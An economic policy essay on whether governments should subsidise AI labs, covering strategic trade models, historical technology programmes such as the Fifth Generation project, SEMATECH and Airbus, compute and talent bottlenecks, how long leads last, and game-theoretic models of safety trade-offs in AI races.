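The number of firms has been fixed so far. Suppose instead that it costs 100 to enter the market of the first example, and that firms enter until each sells 10 units at a margin of 10 and just breaks even. The market then holds one home firm and eight foreign ones. If the home state pays its firm 10 per unit, the firm sells 20 units, one foreign firm leaves, and the price stays the same. The home country gains 100 instead of nothing. When foreign firms enter and leave freely, theory can favour a subsidy under price competition as well.

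Entry at home has the opposite effect. If any home firm can claim a subsidy of 5 per unit, new firms enter until each sells 10 units at a margin of only 5. The subsidy covers the rest of their entry costs, so the firms break even while taxpayers lose 50 on each of them. A state-backed foreign lab may also stay in the market despite losing money, and then the home country never gets the gain from driving it out.

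Learning by doing could make a temporary subsidy worth more. In the two-firm example, a subsidy of 25 raises the home firm's output by 16⅔ units and lowers its rival's by 8⅓. If a firm's later unit cost falls by 0.3 for each extra unit it makes now, and rises by 0.3 for each unit fewer, the home firm's unit cost is 5 lower in the next round and its rival's is 2.5 higher. The home firm then earns 1,406 without any further subsidy, and the rival 900.

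A firm that keeps the benefits of its own learning already has a reason to sell cheaply at first, and investors can cover the early losses, as they have for AI labs. The case for public money is stronger when investors won't wait long enough for a return, or when other domestic companies learn from the firm's experience without paying for it.

### Research that leaks

Research spillovers between home companies strengthen the case for a subsidy, but spillovers to a foreign competitor reduce the benefit to the country. In the two-firm example, if research lowers the home firm's costs by 10 and its foreign rival's costs by a smaller amount, the country gains less than it would if only the home firm's costs fell.

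| Share of the cost saving that reaches the rival | Home income | Rival's income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 900 |
| Half | 1,469 | 1,111 |
| All | 1,344 | 1,344 |

The home country still gains in every row, before subtracting the cost of the research. But if half the saving leaks to the rival, the research no longer hurts the rival, and if all of it leaks, both countries gain equally. A state that wants to take profits from its rival should therefore subsidise research whose results stay at home. A state that cares only about its own income may also want to pay for research that everyone can use.

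The same reasoning applies to the foreign subsidy. If Chinese public money helps a lab publish an open model, American companies can build on it for free. The subsidy may take customers from American labs, but it also lowers costs for American users and gives American researchers new methods to copy. Matching it solely because of the lost customers would ignore these benefits.

Goldfarb and Trefler, in *AI and International Trade*, warn that the advice from such theories depends heavily on exactly how scale matters and how knowledge spreads.

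### Network effects

A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable as more people use it. Each buyer ignores the benefit to other users, so people buy too little, and a subsidy can correct this. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) adds these effects to a model with one firm in each of two countries and all the customers in the home country. Each government subsidises its own firm's research, and the home government can also tax or subsidise the foreign firm's sales.

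Their model gives some support to answering a subsidy with a subsidy, because when one state pays a larger share of its firm's research costs, the other state's best share rises too. With moderate network effects and moderately similar products, their formula implies that a state whose rival goes from paying nothing to paying half of its firm's research costs should raise its own share from about 4.5 percent to 7.4 percent, much less than a full match. Its best share would still rise without network effects, because it is subsidising research instead of sales.

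Competition between the two governments can make both countries better off than if neither had intervened. This requires strong network effects and products that are either weak substitutes or used together. If the products are closer substitutes, the home country gains and the exporting country loses in all the cases Hashimzade and Sun calculate. When the products are substitutes, both countries gain only if the home country subsidises imports, which for Washington would mean paying Americans to use Chinese models. Hashimzade and Sun chose their numbers as illustrations and did not estimate them from any real industry.

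### Who keeps the money

The company that receives a subsidy may not keep the benefit, and the customers it is meant to help may not get it either. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies government subsidies for using AI models. In the paper's setup, a developer sells access to its model to another company, which adapts it for its own customers. With practice, that company learns to adapt the same developer's model more cheaply, which gives it a reason not to switch to a new competitor's model.

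If this learning is strong enough, the developer may keep its fee low at first so that its customer gains experience and stays. A subsidy increases use of the AI model at any given fee, which makes a high fee more tempting. The developer can then raise its fee by more than the subsidy. For example, if it charged $10 and the government started paying $2 of the fee, it might raise the fee to $13, and its customer would pay $11 instead of $10. It would also share less of the information that makes the AI model easier to adapt. In the economic model, society is worse off even before counting the government's spending.

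Xu and colleagues also find a case in which a small subsidy benefits both developers, the company adapting the model, and its users. This can happen when learning is weaker and the developer has been limiting openness to keep its customer from leaving. A government therefore needs to know how the developer will respond to a subsidy. It could also agree with the developer on a maximum fee and terms of access before paying.

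A subsidy to the lab can end up with its suppliers. If chip makers can't produce more chips this year, and the government pays labs $5,000 towards each chip, the labs will bid the price up by about $5,000 and get no more chips than before. If chip makers can expand production a little, the labs keep part of the money. Suppose a 1 percent higher price brings 0.25 percent more chips to market and reduces the number that buyers want by 0.75 percent. The labs then keep about a quarter of a small subsidy, and the chip makers get the rest.

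Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each part of the supply chain is. His index adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of ten companies with equal shares scores 1,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Part of the supply chain | Index |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 |
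| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 |

These scores suggest that suppliers are better placed than labs to keep a subsidy, though a high score does not prove that a company can raise its price. It also matters whether the supplier can expand and how much of the final cost its product makes up. Akimitsu notes that even a large increase in the price of some minerals would barely change the cost of the finished product. Chips are a much bigger part of a lab's costs. Many of the concentrated suppliers are abroad, and subsidy money that reaches those firms adds nothing to American income.

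### Which case AI resembles

AI labs compete in several of these ways at once. They compete first in research. They then commit to data centres years in advance, which resembles the quantity model because a lab that has built a lot of capacity has reason to use it. Finally, they compete on price, and free open models make that competition harsher. A research subsidy therefore has a better theoretical basis than a payment for each sale, provided that the results don't leak abroad and the lab would not have done the research anyway.

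Profit-shifting looks like a weak argument for support today. Akimitsu's index for the use of frontier models is at the level that about nine equal companies would produce. If five were American and four foreign, the best subsidy in the linear example would be zero. The leading labs are also losing money, so there is little current profit to shift. Supporters of a subsidy have to rely on future profits, which might come if only two or three labs can afford the largest models. The two-firm example could then become more relevant, but nobody knows which labs would survive or how much they would earn.

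In much of the market, American and Chinese labs also do not compete on equal terms, because laws and security concerns keep some customers from using the other country's models. A subsidy can shift profits only by winning customers who would consider both, such as companies in third countries like India or Brazil.

### When a state wants to stay ahead

Brander defines strategic trade policy by competition between firms, and explicitly leaves out policy whose purpose is military. Yet a government that fears its rival may accept a lower income if the rival loses more. The linear example can include this preference by subtracting some fraction *θ* of the rival's income from the home country's own. The best subsidy becomes

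[100(1 + 2*θ*) − (1 − *θ*)*r*]/(4 + 2*θ*).

When *θ* is zero, the best subsidy is given by the earlier formula. When *θ* is one half, it is 40 − *r*/10, so the state pays a larger subsidy than before but still cuts it slightly when its rival's subsidy rises. When *θ* is 1, the state cares only about the gap between the two incomes and pays 50 whatever its rival does. If one state does this and the other pays no subsidy, the first earns 1,111, the same as with no subsidies, while its rival's income falls from 1,111 to 278. If both do it, neither earns anything. Only a state that cares more about its rival's losses than its own gains should raise its subsidy in response to a rival's increase.

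The case for full matching is stronger if security depends on output. In the linear example, the difference between the two firms' output equals the difference between their subsidies, so a state that must produce as much as its rival has to match the rival's subsidy in full, unless it can close the gap some other way. Compared with the best reply, matching a subsidy of 25 lowers national income by only 9, while matching a subsidy of 40 lowers it by 139. A government could reasonably accept either loss if falling behind would endanger the country, as it does in some models of a security race.

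Raising the rival's costs is another way to stay ahead. If export controls add 25 to the rival firm's cost per unit, the home country earns 1,736 and its rival 278, with no public spending. That calculation leaves out American chip makers' lost sales and the effort the rival then puts into making its own chips. A subsidy avoids both effects, but it makes the firms equal only in units sold, which is what the economic model measures. Two labs can sell the same amount of AI while one has a much more dangerous model that it has not released.

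## What earlier matching programmes achieved, and what public money could add now

At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japanese officials described to foreign delegations a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. By 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community had each begun a public programme in response. This is the closest precedent for the present argument about matching, because the rival was investing in AI and other governments feared for their own computer industries. Enough time has also passed to see what each government got for its money.

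### The Fifth Generation and the replies to it

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Engineers grouped earlier computers into four generations by their hardware, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors. The fifth would combine parallel processing, in which many processors work on one problem at once, with logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

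| Programme | Years | Budget | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–92 | ¥54 billion | A central institute with engineers from the computer makers |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States) | 1983–93 | $1 billion | Universities, defence contractors and computer companies |
| Alvey Programme (Britain) | 1984–90 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public | Joint teams from companies and universities |
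| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–88 | 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro), half of it public | Joint teams from several member states |

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the American programme. It paid for faster chips and new computer designs, and for three demonstrations that would use them: a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Alvey and ESPRIT had civilian aims and shared the cost of their research with industry. A group of American companies pooled their own money in a research consortium in Austin, Texas, which lasted until 2000.

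The three public responses together cost roughly $2.6 billion at 1984 exchange rates, more than six times Ishikawa's figure for the Japanese project. The comparison is rough, because the European totals include money from companies and all three programmes covered more than AI. Even so, these governments were reacting to what they feared Japan would achieve rather than matching its budget.

The engineers in Tokyo built five models of their machine, one of them with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, the online museum of Japan's computing society, but hardly anyone wanted them. MITI gave the software away, but the market still showed little interest, according to The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*. Ordinary microprocessors were improving so quickly that special machines for logic programming soon had little advantage.

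Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that MITI intended the project as basic research for the benefit of the international community, not as a way to make Japanese industry more competitive. If they are right, foreign governments were responding to a plan that Japan didn't have. But their defence came after the machines had failed to sell, and The Asia Business Daily reports that there was a plan to bring the computer to market by 1991.

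Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence either. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, doubted that AI was the next big advance and sharply cut its funding. But engineers later built on the programme's vehicle research to develop driverless cars. Alvey's official evaluators, from the universities of Sussex and Manchester, concluded that it had met most of its technical aims but had not made British industry more competitive. In 1990, the year Alvey ended, Fujitsu, which had taken part in the Fifth Generation project, bought 80 percent of ICL, an Alvey participant and Britain's largest computer maker.

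The earlier programmes were judged most favourably for changing how researchers worked together. Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that European companies and universities had very little contact before 1981, even within one country. Delegations to Japan came home believing that it organised industrial research better and might come to lead the world in computers. European governments then made joint research their normal way of funding the field. Treleaven worked at University College London, which took part in these collaborations, so he was not a neutral judge, but Alvey's evaluators also credited that programme with bringing companies and universities together. Europe could have made this reform without a Japanese threat.

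Much of each side's AI money went into programs that follow rules written by people, and into special hardware to run them. Today's models descend mainly from neural networks, which got little of that money, and they run on a kind of chip that companies first developed for video games. Copying a rival's approach protects a state from falling behind on that approach but does nothing to find a better one. Suppose that only one of three approaches will work, and each is equally likely to do so. If the home state copies the rival, both succeed or both fail. If it backs a different approach, it is equally likely to win, to lose, or to fail along with the rival. A government will copy if it fears defeat above all, but it should back a different approach if it mainly wants the technology, because copying leaves two approaches untried.

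### SEMATECH

A few years later, the United States copied a Japanese way of organising research. Japanese chip makers had worked together in government-backed projects in the late 1970s, and by the mid-1980s they were taking market share from American companies. In 1987 fourteen American chip makers formed SEMATECH, a consortium to research chip manufacturing. It had about $200 million a year, half from the Defense Department. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and remained free to do its own research.

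Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked what the public half of SEMATECH's funding had achieved. SEMATECH might have committed its members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, in which case their total research spending should have risen. Or it might have stopped them from duplicating each other's work, in which case they could have spent less and learned just as much. Irwin and Klenow argue that only extra research justifies a subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing research have every reason to pay for the sharing themselves.

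They compared members with non-members, using the accounts of 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993. After adjusting for each company's usual spending, its age and each year's conditions, they found that membership was associated with a fall in research spending equal to between 1 and 1.8 percent of sales. In 1991 that came to about $300 million, three times the annual subsidy. Measured in research spending, the subsidy's additionality (the part of a subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy) was therefore negative. That could still be a good result if members got the same knowledge for less money.

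The estimate is shaky, partly because the sample included only six of the fourteen founders and companies had chosen whether to join. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found substantial errors in the reported results, added companies and extended the data to 1998. Their estimates still tended to show lower spending by members, but the margins of error were large and the results depended on which companies and years they included. They also reject the conclusion about subsidies. Companies that plan research together may spend less even when they account for the benefits to each other, so a fall in spending doesn't show why they cooperated.

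Flamm and Wang give more weight to the members' decision to pay more after the subsidy ended in 1996. The members evidently valued the consortium, which also means that it no longer needed public money by then. It may have needed that money at the start, when fourteen competitors had to be persuaded to share a laboratory.

The American industry recovered in those years, and in 1992 the government's auditors praised SEMATECH for showing that such a consortium could improve an industry's technological position. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million in return for about $17 million a year. But Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar also fell, a trade agreement weakened Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. Three members had left by early 1993, complaining that the consortium had turned to handing out grants to equipment makers.

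SEMATECH sold no chips and its members went on competing, so it was not a national champion. A similar programme for AI would pay for something that all the labs need and none sells, such as better protection against spies.

### Airbus and Boeing

Public money did create a lasting competitor in aircraft. France and Germany backed the founding of Airbus in 1970, and Spain and Britain joined later. Their main tool was launch aid, in which governments lent Airbus part of the cost of developing a new aircraft and Airbus repaid them through a levy on each sale. If the aircraft sold badly, the governments lost money. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding.

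American officials called launch aid unfair. European officials replied that Boeing received research money from NASA and the Pentagon, and tax breaks from the states where it built its aircraft. In 1992 the two sides agreed to limit launch aid to a third of an aircraft's development cost and to cap indirect support. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization, and the European Union filed its own complaint. The WTO found that both had broken the rules. In 2019 its arbitrators allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and in 2020 they allowed the EU to put tariffs on about $4 billion of American goods. In 2021 the two sides suspended these tariffs for five years.

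Each side was right that the other subsidised its aircraft maker, and each used this to defend its own subsidies. Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik later estimated from the demand for wide-body aircraft that prices rose by about 3.7 percent after the 1992 subsidy limits, which is consistent with a 5 percent rise in the makers' costs. So airlines had been receiving part of the benefit from both sides' subsidies, as buyers do in the trade models.

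A latecomer has more time to catch up in aircraft than in AI. An airliner can sell for decades, so a company that arrives ten years late can still win customers, whereas an AI model loses most of its value within months. The governments that backed Airbus did not always choose well. Britain and France also paid for Concorde, a supersonic airliner that only their own national airlines bought. Airbus used launch aid for the A380, the largest airliner ever made, and stopped building it in 2021 after delivering 251.

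### When the state is the only customer

People who want a crash programme for AI usually mention the Manhattan Project or Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon in 1969. In both, the government was the only customer. No investor would have paid for an atomic bomb or a Moon landing, so almost none of the work would have happened without public money. Private companies did much of it under contract. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

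Success was also easy to recognise, since the bomb would explode or not and the astronauts would land or not. Scientists already understood most of the physics, and the remaining work was very hard engineering. The Manhattan Project's managers hedged by trying several methods in parallel for producing bomb material. AGI has no test that everyone accepts, and researchers don't agree on how to build it.

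The government's orders also helped start an industry. In 1962 it bought all the integrated circuits made in the United States, mostly for missiles and Apollo, at about $50 each. By 1968 the average price had fallen to a little over $2, and the government's share of purchases to 37 percent. Its orders made such a difference because private customers would not pay the early prices. The leading AI labs, however, already have millions of private customers. Public orders could still add something if they were for products that companies don't want, such as models that run on a military network cut off from the internet.

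The American data-centre build-out is larger than the Manhattan Project and Apollo were at their peaks, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. A government that copied the size of those programmes would mostly be paying for what companies are already doing.

### What famous cases leave out

In the programmes that worked, managers knew what would count as success, public money bought something that companies would not have bought themselves, and somebody wanted the result. Concorde met its technical goals, but airlines turned it down because it burned too much fuel and carried too few passengers. A handful of cases can't show which of these conditions matters most.

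Famous cases are also a poor sample. Suppose governments run 100 programmes and 20 of them succeed. If people remember 80 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, they can name 16 successes and 8 failures. Two thirds of the programmes they know about worked, although the true rate was one in five. Critics of industrial policy can make the opposite mistake by citing mostly failures such as Concorde. Even a complete list of successes would not show how many would have happened without public money.

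Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, avoid some of these problems by studying whole industries in many rich countries, and individual companies in France. They ask whether government-funded research, especially for defence, adds to private research or displaces it. Because governments may fund industries that are growing anyway, the researchers use only the part of each industry's funding predicted by changes in defence research, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. When government-funded research rose by 10 percent, privately funded research rose by 5 to 6 percent. An earlier version of the paper estimated 4.3 percent.

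Moretti and colleagues provide good evidence that public research money does not generally drive out private money. If the government pays for $20 billion of an industry's research and companies pay for $80 billion, an extra $2 billion from the government leads companies to add about $4 billion. The study also found that public research in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad, so a state that funds research to get ahead may also help its rivals.

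But the percentage does not apply directly to AI. American public contracts and grants for AI averaged about $1.7 billion a year between 2013 and 2024, while Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Applying the percentage to these sums would imply that an extra $170 million of public money would bring in $36 billion of private money, which is not believable. The estimate comes from ordinary research budgets, but most of the $725 billion pays for buildings and machines, and the private total is more than 400 times the public one.

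The effect of public money also depends on who receives it. The economist Sabrina Howell compared small energy companies that had narrowly won a federal research grant with ones that had narrowly missed out. An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, and the grants helped most when companies were short of money. A leading AI lab in a boom is neither small nor short of money.

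### What a subsidy would add to AI investment

The four companies plan to spend about $2 billion a day, a useful yardstick for public programmes. If four-fifths of a subsidy pays for data centres that companies would have built anyway, each extra dollar of investment costs the public five dollars.

| Public money a year | If all of it is additional | If a fifth is additional |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (the SEMATECH subsidy, not adjusted for inflation) | 70 minutes of the companies' spending | 15 minutes |
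| $10 billion | 5 days | 1 day |
| $59 billion (the average of China's draft data-centre plan) | 30 days | 6 days |

One fifth is only an assumption, but a tax credit could produce roughly that ratio. Suppose the government pays 10 percent of the four companies' capital spending. If they respond by spending 10 percent more, the credit costs about $80 billion and adds $72.5 billion in capital spending. If shortages of chips and power hold the increase to 2 percent, the credit costs about $74 billion and adds $14.5 billion, or roughly one extra dollar for every five the government spends.

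A grant to one lab can also look more effective than it is, because the lab may use the money to outbid a domestic competitor for chips. Officials who judge the programme by the lab's new data centre will count all its chips as gains, including any the competitor would otherwise have bought.

This would change in a slump. If investors halved their spending, chips would go unsold and builders would have little work, so a public order could use both without outbidding anyone. The same $10 billion might then be almost entirely additional. The government would therefore do best to spend when AI looks like a disappointment, but fewer voters are likely to want to pay for it then.

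### Power, chips, people or security

Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in determining which labs can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. At the labs for which Epoch has figures, most of this money goes on experiments rather than final training runs, so a government can't secure a lead by paying for one large training run.

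Computing power needs both chips and electricity, and spending more money can't quickly increase the supply of either. New chip factories take years to build. A government could order chips far enough ahead to persuade suppliers to expand, as it did with integrated circuits, but companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend can do this themselves. Electricity supply is also slow to expand and open to private funding, but the state controls the permits. Approving a transmission line sooner could add more computing power than a large grant to a lab that is waiting for the line, at far lower cost. Public money could also help build the line, because it would serve many users and no single lab has reason to pay for all of it.

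Skilled people are scarce too. Epoch reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for China's lower prices. At that salary, $1 billion would pay nearly 2,900 of them for a year. If they came from other American labs, the country would gain no researchers. More visas and university places would add some, but a student who starts a doctorate now will not join a lab for several years.

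At a leading lab, public money would probably add most if it were spent on security, because competition gives labs reason to neglect it even when they have plenty of money. Outside the leading labs, developers are often limited by lack of money. A university group or a small country's developer may have no other way to pay for chips, so a few million dollars could fund work that would not otherwise happen, though that work wouldn't put the country ahead at the frontier.

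### How long a lead would last

If a lab's computing power grows fourfold each year and its progress depends on nothing else, an extra 10 percent would put it about 25 days ahead of schedule, and doubling its computing power would put it six months ahead. For OpenAI, whose spending plan averages $175 billion a year, doubling could require roughly another $175 billion a year. The lab would return to its old schedule once the extra money stopped.

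Competitors also follow quickly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give the best public measure of how soon a capability spreads. Epoch AI tracks them with an index that combines many tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly hacking skills spread to them.

| Who trails whom | On what | Delay | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones | General index | About 3 months | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
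| Open models behind closed ones | General index | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Open models behind closed ones | Cyber skills | 4–7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Open models behind closed ones | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Open models behind closed ones | Cyber skills | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Chinese models behind American ones | General index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

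The newer estimates of the gap are longer than four months, but they come from narrower tests and don't show that the general gap has grown. AISI found that the gap it measured in cyber tasks had narrowed from 6–10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

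These delays may understate the lead. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and a lab that keeps its best model private for three months is further ahead than comparisons of released models show. The delays also measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. A follower that is four months behind and advances at half the leader's speed will need eight months to get there.

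Followers catch up partly by using the leader's work. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs had built similar models, some with far less computing power. Labs can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. Epoch's rough guess is that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but not enough to make up for having a tenth as much as the leader. A subsidy that improves the leading model also gives followers better answers to train on.

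Epoch thinks the gap between American and Chinese labs is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, mainly because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. The gap could grow if the leading labs' models speed up those labs' research. It may already matter less to customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

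The American lead in atomic weapons lasted four years. A lead of a few months in AI can still be valuable if people use it well, for example to repair software before attackers have equally good tools. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to find flaws and deliver the repairs while they are still ahead. Helping hospitals and power companies install repairs within days might do more for a country's safety than paying a lab to extend its lead from four months to five.

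## Whether government support makes the race safer or more dangerous

A longer lead makes a country safer only if the leading lab uses some of it to be careful. Staff time and chips used to test a model for dangerous behaviour aren't available for making it more capable, a conflict known as the safety-performance trade-off. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If he is right, public money that only speeds up development will make a disaster more likely.

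### Why teams in a race cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work starts from this model. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

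A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster. A high *μ* means capability matters much more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it was going to win 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

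*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or when *s* reaches 1, if the formula gives more than that. More teams lower *s* because a team that will probably lose has less reason to protect its own victory. More enmity lowers it because losing hurts more.

The other two versions give the teams more information. If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *μ* at 1.5, the chance of disaster is as follows.

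| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Information raises the risk here because a team that learns it is weak sees recklessness as its best hope, and two teams that learn they are evenly matched know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. In the last row, however, the race is slightly safer when everyone knows everything than when each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to be the best of five.

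The last column somewhat supports backing the leader. If *e* is 1 and the leading lab is 0.3 ahead, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. A subsidy that adds another 0.3 to its lead cuts the risk to 40 percent. The same subsidy paid to the second lab would make the two labs level and disaster certain. But this result holds only if the leader uses its entire extra lead for safety. It does so in the model because it knows exactly how far ahead it is and bears the full harm of a disaster, neither of which is true of a real lab.

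### The size of the lead and what rivals know about it

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. It defines decisiveness as how reliably a lead in performance produces victory. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 percent if it is 10, and 99 percent if it is 50. Cutting corners on safety helps a state more when small leads decide the race, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

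Luck also affects whether open information makes the race safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if one is far ahead and take more risks if they are close. In the main example, open information is safer than private information until decisiveness reaches 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as scientists become surer of what will work. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger. A lab that tells officials that AGI is certain and close may therefore encourage them to accept risks that the evidence doesn't justify.

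Their historical examples are less convincing than their algebra. They attribute the American missile build-up to private information and a gap that the United States wrongly thought was large. Their example of public information and a small gap is the space race, since the first American satellite followed Sputnik by less than four months. But both races involved the same two countries in the same months, and Sputnik also increased fear of a missile gap. The United States sped up in both cases, so comparing them can't show which kind of information is safer.

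Two of the paper's extensions are important for AI. If the loser's systems can also cause a disaster, both states take less care, because each state's own caution protects it less. Subsidising the leader would not make a reckless laggard's systems safer. And if an autocracy minds disasters less than a democracy does, the democracy takes more risks against it than it would against another democracy.

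The danger also depends on how far behind the laggard is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. They find that a capable and very hostile laggard, however, will gamble on an unsafe system while it is behind but become more careful if it catches up, because it can then compete without taking such a large risk. The leader may respond to the gamble by taking more risks itself, to end the race first.

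A subsidy for the leading American lab could therefore have opposite effects depending on where it leaves China. Chinese labs might give up if it put the lead out of reach, but they might start to gamble if they had been level and it left them a little behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, but nobody knows whether a gap of that size would lead Chinese labs to give up or gamble. Stafford and colleagues note that third countries might in some cases reduce the danger by helping either side, but caution against treating this as general advice. They think reducing hostility may work better, and in their model more hostility never makes the race safer.

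### When each side expects the other to go ahead

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has a gloomier result, that the size of a disaster has no effect on when states deploy AGI. Two states compete to deploy it first. The leader pays a cost *I*, and the AI is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, it produces a value *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. If it is not, both states lose *D*. The payoffs are

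leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a state leads or follows. A state choosing between the two can therefore ignore this loss, and will deploy once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

If *I* is 10, *π* is 0.8 and the winner takes everything, that happens when *V* reaches 12.5. But when *D* is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* is above 37.5, and when *D* is 1,000, only if *V* is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A bigger possible disaster widens this region but doesn't delay deployment.

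The result assumes that if a state waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. As in the RAND model, restraint can't prevent the disaster once the rival is racing. If there is even a 10 percent chance that the rival would also hold back, in which case neither state gains or loses anything, *D* no longer cancels out. With *D* at 1,000, the state should then wait until *V* reaches 37.5 instead of 12.5. Waiting becomes more attractive as the rival becomes more likely to hold back, so evidence about the rival's intentions is valuable even after a race has begun.

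Tan also shows how a belief in one's own caution can speed up a race. If a state thinks its AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, and *D* is 1,000, going first reduces the expected loss by 100. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even an AI with no economic value. Tan cites similar reasoning from leaders of AI companies, including Altman's view that an American-led, democratic AGI is the only protection against authoritarian alternatives, and Musk's claim to have founded xAI to correct its competitors' mistakes. Two rivals can each believe they are the careful one, and public support based on that belief would then speed up both.

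Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, are more hopeful, because labs in their model can see each other stop. Each of two firms develops its technology until it chooses to stop for good, then keeps earning money from what it has built. Further development raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm whose rival stands still should continue if the percentage gain in its profits is larger than the added risk. For example, if another month of work would raise profits by 2 percent, the firm should continue only if that month's chance of disaster is below 2 percent.

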